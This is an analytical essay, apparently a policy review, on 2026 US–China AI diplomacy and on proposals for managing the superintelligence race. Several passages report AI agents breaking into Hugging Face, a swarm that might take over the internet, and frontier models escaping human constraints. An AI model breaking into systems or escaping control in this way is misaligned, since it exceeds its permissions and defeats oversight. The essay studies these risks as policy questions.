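Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both. Their main precedent is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss encounters at sea. The agreement still exists, which supports their case, but China cancelled the meetings held under it, among others, in 2022.

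American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting constructive, according to Xu and Yang (2024), in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. The Americans described such talks as part of "responsibly managing competition", while the Chinese stressed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, the two governments agreed to hold a second round. But the channel did not continue under the next US president, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how it had been staffed.

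The talks of that period produced one result. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement is worth having, but it was easy to make because neither president wanted a computer to be able to start a nuclear war. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and neither can check what the other's command system does. An analysis from Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and suggests that the two sides look for red lines both could accept. A limit on attempts to build superintelligence would be much harder to agree on than the Lima statement, because it would forbid what companies in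 both countries are openly working towards.

### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the White House had added "respect" before "fairness", matching the Chinese wording. The phrase omits "competition", as Beijing would have wanted, but commits neither country to anything specific. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying strategic competition. After the visit, however, China announced that the two countries would hold a new dialogue on AI.

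US–China talks on AI began in September, with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side. They were the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This link to trade gives the AI talks powerful backers, but a collapse of the trade negotiations could now end the AI talks too.

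Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The lists agree on the main points. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange in November, and establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes nearly the same sentences from the White House, but with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of AI in describing the dialogue and the incidents.

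The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list of eight results doesn't include the new term. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including chatbots, so a Super Intelligence Dialogue is a dialogue about AI in general. If the two governments ever wanted to ban superintelligence in the stricter sense, American officials would now need another name for it.

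Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

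The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face last summer, a quick warning from Washington would help. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety China warns that a government could mistake a malfunction like this for a deliberate attack. Beijing would have reason to believe the warning, since governments don't like to admit that one of their companies has lost control of an AI. But if a Chinese datacentre failed for no clear reason, Beijing would have much less reason to believe an American denial of sabotage, because a saboteur would deny it too.

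The September visit also produced a promise about military communication. According to Xinhua's list, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing and handling crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

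Bessent raised expectations before the third meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" would mean. Because neither side has described the guardrails, it is hard to tell what would count as keeping or breaking the agreement.

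Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they did, their agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

However, Bessent said at one point in the interview that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that it covered only "major military actions". Letting a drone pick its own targets in an attack that a general has approved would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The difference matters because drones are a large part of the military competition that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

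The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That is consistent with what Bessent reported, and governments often leave things out of their summaries. But an American official could also have taken such a general statement for a promise.

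| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue | In writing, from both governments |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents | In writing, from both governments |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | Not on the list | In writing, from Washington only |
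| Military crisis memorandum (September) | Faster work on crisis communication | To conclude as soon as possible | A promise to write an agreement |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Agreed in principle, no definition | Not in the summary | Trump's remark in an interview |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed | Not in the summary, though Xi called for human control of AI | Bessent's remark in an interview |

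The gap between remarks and written commitments could cause disputes later. If Washington believes that China has promised to keep humans in charge of military AI, and then sees a Chinese exercise with autonomous drones, it may conclude that Beijing has broken its promise, while Beijing may think it never made one.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day, and the three did agree to a joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic and noted that it set no timetable. Even so, a nuclear dialogue would be some progress, because China has long resisted one, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those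 of the United States and Russia.

### The competition carried on

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas datacentres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they couldn't buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the restrictions would test the two countries' truce.

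Hendrycks and colleagues accept competition over chips, so the restrictions don't contradict their strategy. But the restrictions apply equally to a Chinese supermarket that rents chips in Malaysia to plan deliveries and to a laboratory that trains a frontier model there. Beijing may therefore see them as an attempt to keep China poorer.

The United States has also been organising its allies. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration with Japan, South Korea and other partners, and India joined in February 2026. The members promise to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and datacentres, partly to reduce their dependence on China. China has answered with a coalition of its own. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly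 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at the UN Security Council in September against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology.

These blocs are a fairly peaceful form of rivalry, but they make a shared rule on superintelligence harder to write. If one bloc proposed a rule, the other would suspect that it was meant to help the proposing bloc's companies.

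Trump has opposed shared rules on AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day he welcomed Xi to the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen, on the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

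Some of this is probably for an American audience, and Bessent's proposal for an incident channel shows that the administration does more in private than Trump's posts suggest. But in June Bessent, who leads the talks, called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI for the United States, according to Seth (2026) in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Anyone who believes that will find it hard to accept a limit that might let China catch up, even if the limit also reduces the chance of losing control of an AI.

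The two sides distrust each other in all of these talks. A few weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Edelman, discussing unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the talks depend on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Distrust needn't prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union reached one in 1972 without trusting each other, although they could check compliance by counting each other's missile silos from space.

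### A warning in *Qiushi*

If Chinese leaders came to fear superintelligence itself, they would have a reason to limit it whether or not they trusted Washington. The November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is the best public sign that some of them might fear it. The essay warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival and argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs's post on Trump and superintelligence.

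*Qiushi* tells party officials what ideas are acceptable, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise the subject, but it does not tell them to slow anything down. The essay was about the problems of governing AI globally. It could be both a sincere warning and useful diplomacy, because China has an interest in appearing more responsible than a US president who rejects global rules.

The essay is encouraging in one respect, because a government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has less reason to build one, whatever its rival threatens. It would also have more reason to fear an American project, even one with no military purpose. That fear could lead Beijing to ask for inspections or to plan sabotage, depending partly on whether the AI Dialogue gave it a serious way to make the request.

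### Have they separated ordinary competition from a superintelligence bid?

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits recursive self-improvement. The incident channel is for things that go wrong, but if OpenAI finished its automated researcher in 2028 and then removed the human supervisors, there might be no incident to report until it was too late. Comparing tests of models before their release would also miss recursive self-improvement, because a company could run the whole process on models it never released. A rule about keeping humans in military decisions doesn't apply to a company's research.

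Xi's principle that AI must always remain under human control comes closest to a limit on the competition. Read literally, it would forbid an intelligence recursion, and it would have forbidden the month-long self-improvement experiment that Alibaba described in September. But Xi has not said that he means the principle to cover research, and Trump has not publicly accepted it even in its general form.

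The two presidents have at least given their officials somewhere to discuss such a limit. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include a limit. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the main topic there is tariffs. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

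## What alternatives have been proposed?

Trump and Xi have agreed to nothing that restricts AI research, and the threat of sabotage may not restrict it either. Three RAND papers propose leaving the competition largely alone and making countries better able to survive it. Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to withstand a rival's lead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes preparing it to handle AI accidents better than its rivals do.

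Others propose slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead over China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt that inspectors can verify.

| Proposal | What states may compete over | What it rules out | Who enforces it | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | Everything, including better models | Attacks on a rival's AI projects | Nobody, though good defences make attacks less useful | A sudden leap to superintelligence |
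| AGI Rideout | Everything | Nothing | Nobody | A lead that arrives faster than defences |
| AI Pentathlon | Everything | Nothing | Each country manages its own risks | A disaster too big to recover from |
| Pacing with a lead | Everything, at a slower pace | Fully automated AI research | Democratic governments, with evaluators inside companies | China catches up |
| Verified halt | Uses of existing AI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | An international coalition with inspectors | A secret project, or no agreement at all |

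### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to reassure anyone, so each country would also watch the other's AI programmes closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would disperse its datacentres, hide or harden some of them, and ensure that essential services could keep running at a reduced level.

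Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He thinks nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that it couldn't escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first.

Mazarr also describes the competitiveness part of *Superintelligence Strategy* as "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first", but that part is about the competition Hendrycks and colleagues would tolerate. His call for continued investment is therefore closer to what they want than he suggests, and the main disagreement is about sabotage.

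Even enemies can keep a promise not to attack certain sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite fighting a war in 1999. The United States and China could do the same with datacentres. But the promise would be much harder to keep if one country expected a listed datacentre to give the other permanent dominance, which neither India nor Pakistan expected of the other's nuclear facilities.

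Two parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict, because he wants each country to know as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding and hardening its own. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fortifying an AI project as a sign of hostile intent if the state also refuses to negotiate. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing followed theirs, Washington might bury a datacentre to feel safer and give Beijing a reason to attack it.

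Protecting AI projects from sabotage also protects bids for superintelligence. In the earlier model, a state had a 50 percent chance of succeeding if nobody interfered, and valued the status quo at 0.45. Suppose that pledges and better defences cut the chance of sabotage to 5 percent for a state that bids and 2 percent for one that doesn't. A bid is then worth 0.475 and holding back is worth 0.44, so the state bids. Mazarr would probably reject the 50 percent figure, since he expects progress to be too gradual for any single project to win everything. If the chance of success were below about 46 percent, the state would hold back.

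His plan is more convincing for smaller dangers. Early in 2026 he predicted a series of "threat moments", in which AI would do serious but limited harm, perhaps starting within months. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Better defences are an obvious answer to such incidents, and a Chinese threat to sabotage American laboratories would hardly have prevented this one.

### Riding out a rival's lead

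Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to "ride out" China reaching artificial general intelligence first. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first warning, which may be false. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new weapons and tactics that AI might give a rival. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

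Riding out a rival's lead in AI, if it worked, would reduce the fear behind both preventive war and a desperate bid for superintelligence, because losing the race would no longer mean losing everything. It also wouldn't need China's agreement. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear power, which suggests that this approach is feasible, at least when the defender has time to add decoys or change its communications.

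An intelligence recursion might take away the time needed to build defenses. A defender can build countermeasures to this year's Chinese drones but can't easily prepare for a weapon that an AI hasn't invented yet. Some countermeasures, such as a much better missile shield, could also frighten China. Being able to survive a rival's lead is also little help if the rival loses control of its AI.

### Can the runner-up win by having fewer accidents?

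Jackson's "pentathlon" consists of five races that earlier RAND work described. Countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, adopt AI across the economy, use it in their armed forces and intelligence services, and dominate the world AI market. In the fifth race, they try to avoid a large-scale disaster.

Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal in the sense used by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated systems with tightly connected parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that already fit this description. In a Deloitte survey of companies using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore thinks countries should aim for the largest net benefit from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He finds that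 neither the American nor the Chinese national AI plan treats managing these risks as a source of advantage.

Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5 percent lower costs from accidents, and eventually overtakes it. How long this takes depends on how costly the accidents are. If AI brings each country b a year, accidents cost the winner c, and the runner-up starts T years late, the runner-up's total benefit overtakes the winner's after

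t = T(b − 0.95c)/(0.05c)

years, as long as c is less than b. For a runner-up that starts two years late, this gives:

| Winner's accident costs, as a share of its benefits from AI | Time until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 362 years |
| 50% | 42 years |
| 90% | 6.4 years |

So a 5 percent advantage matters only if accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in. If they cost more, the winner loses money every year and the runner-up is ahead from the start. Jackson says accidents so far have cost fairly little. A bigger advantage would help much sooner. If accidents cost the winner half its benefits and the runner-up halved those costs, the runner-up would overtake the winner in six years.

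The example also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same benefits as the winner. Jackson gives reasons to expect a monopoly on advanced AI to break down. But in Sytsma's model, an early lead sometimes becomes permanent. If that happened, the runner-up might never catch up, however few accidents it had.

Still, Jackson's argument could make second place look better to a government considering a gamble on superintelligence. That government could recover more cheaply by spending on firebreaks and repair crews while the winner was paying off its datacentres. His four scenarios stop short of human extinction, so we can learn little from them about the outcome that most worries supporters of a halt.

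### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that he had become convinced AI was advancing too fast because it had begun to speed up AI research dramatically and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

One proposal has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic has already begun the first step.

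At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit. Companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Unlike a ban on "fully" automated research, this rule would not require anyone to measure how much of the work people still do. Somebody would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable, and a company might release many small improvements instead of one big one.

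Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period but expects it to have little effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days before each improvement could be used would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by about two weeks. Both are median estimates with a wide range.

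Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is about three months, as Raschka's comparison suggests, working at half speed would use it up in six months and gain three months in total. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two", but that would require a much longer lead or Chinese agreement. This is one reason he wants to keep export controls on chips. Anthropic has also argued that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

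### Is a lead worth that much?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that this is "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in benchmarks, hacking, robots or factories, and these leads may disappear with the next release. Even with a better model, somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will use the drones.

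This is a strong objection to treating any Chinese lead as a catastrophe. It is weaker if the lead is in hacking, which needs few factories, or comes just before an intelligence recursion. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences to match China's. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean and whether the United States could counter it.

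Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. That isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control and will be dangerous even if they don't lose it. Bauschard is more persuasive when he says that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, the situation Fearon's theory of preventive war describes.

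China may also refuse to cooperate on these terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both countries slow down. The threat could persuade China to negotiate, but it would also make economic competition more coercive.

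Others doubt that the American half of the plan would work. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can punish the bank. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The November essay partly answers him, since Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) instead objects to slowing down at all.

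### A halt that inspectors can check

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

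MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that could serve as the basis for such a deal. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, while a cluster of 100,000 would take seven hours.

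Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that armed forces would give up capabilities such as expert hacking, or trust each other to do so. MIRI proposes building the means to check. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory and monitor what large clusters are used for. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that a country could use alone and others that would need both countries' cooperation.

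Chip tracking would work better against a huge new training run than against research on new methods, which a few people could do with little hardware. The draft acknowledges that such methods could undermine the limits. Inspectors would also need access to military datacentres, where governments have the most to hide.

The objection about armed forces is strongest for capabilities that they could use safely. They have an obvious use for an AI that is an expert hacker, but much less for a superintelligence that might not obey orders. Root's game between the United States and China supports this. In the initial version, both countries choose sabotage. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, these could create the conditions for cooperation, though mainly on stopping dangerous AI from spreading.

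Politics is currently a bigger obstacle. Josefely cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so a slowdown might be popular. But the official US–China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for narrower cooperation, such as containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through other countries. This would need neither trust nor a slowdown, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

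### What evidence could settle, and what it couldn't

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. If an intelligence recursion takes a decade, Mazarr's defences can keep up and the pause Lifland wants is less urgent. If it takes a few months, neither those defences nor Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures are likely to be ready. Measuring how fast laboratories are progressing can gradually narrow this disagreement.

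Survivability is also partly a question of fact. Engineers can test whether a power grid keeps running after an AI-led attack, and navies can test whether new sensors find their submarines, but nobody can test whether a country would survive a superintelligence. People who believe a country could survive one, as Fearon mostly does, have less reason to accept a halt to its development or to fear coming second in the race.

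The two governments could learn more about verification without first agreeing to slow down. For example, each could let the other's experts try to hide a training run in a test datacentre and see whether inspectors found it. The case for a halt would be much stronger if inspectors usually succeeded, but even Amodei's third step would be in doubt if they usually failed.

People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about what to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 to 5 percent but raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 20 to 40 percent. Slowing down would then be worth it only to someone who considers extinction more than four times as bad as Chinese dominance. An American official and a farmer in Kenya might disagree about that, although extinction would kill them both.

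Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, distinguishes between a leader's special duty to protect the country's own citizens and the duty not to let grave harm come to anyone, whatever their nationality. Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies with too great a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and favour their own citizens only when choosing among the rest, rather than simply balancing the two duties. If the highest acceptable risk of extinction were 1 percent, both options in the example would be unacceptable, and the leader would have to look for a third. Someone who believed that no safer option existed, or that life under Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, would probably reject that limit.
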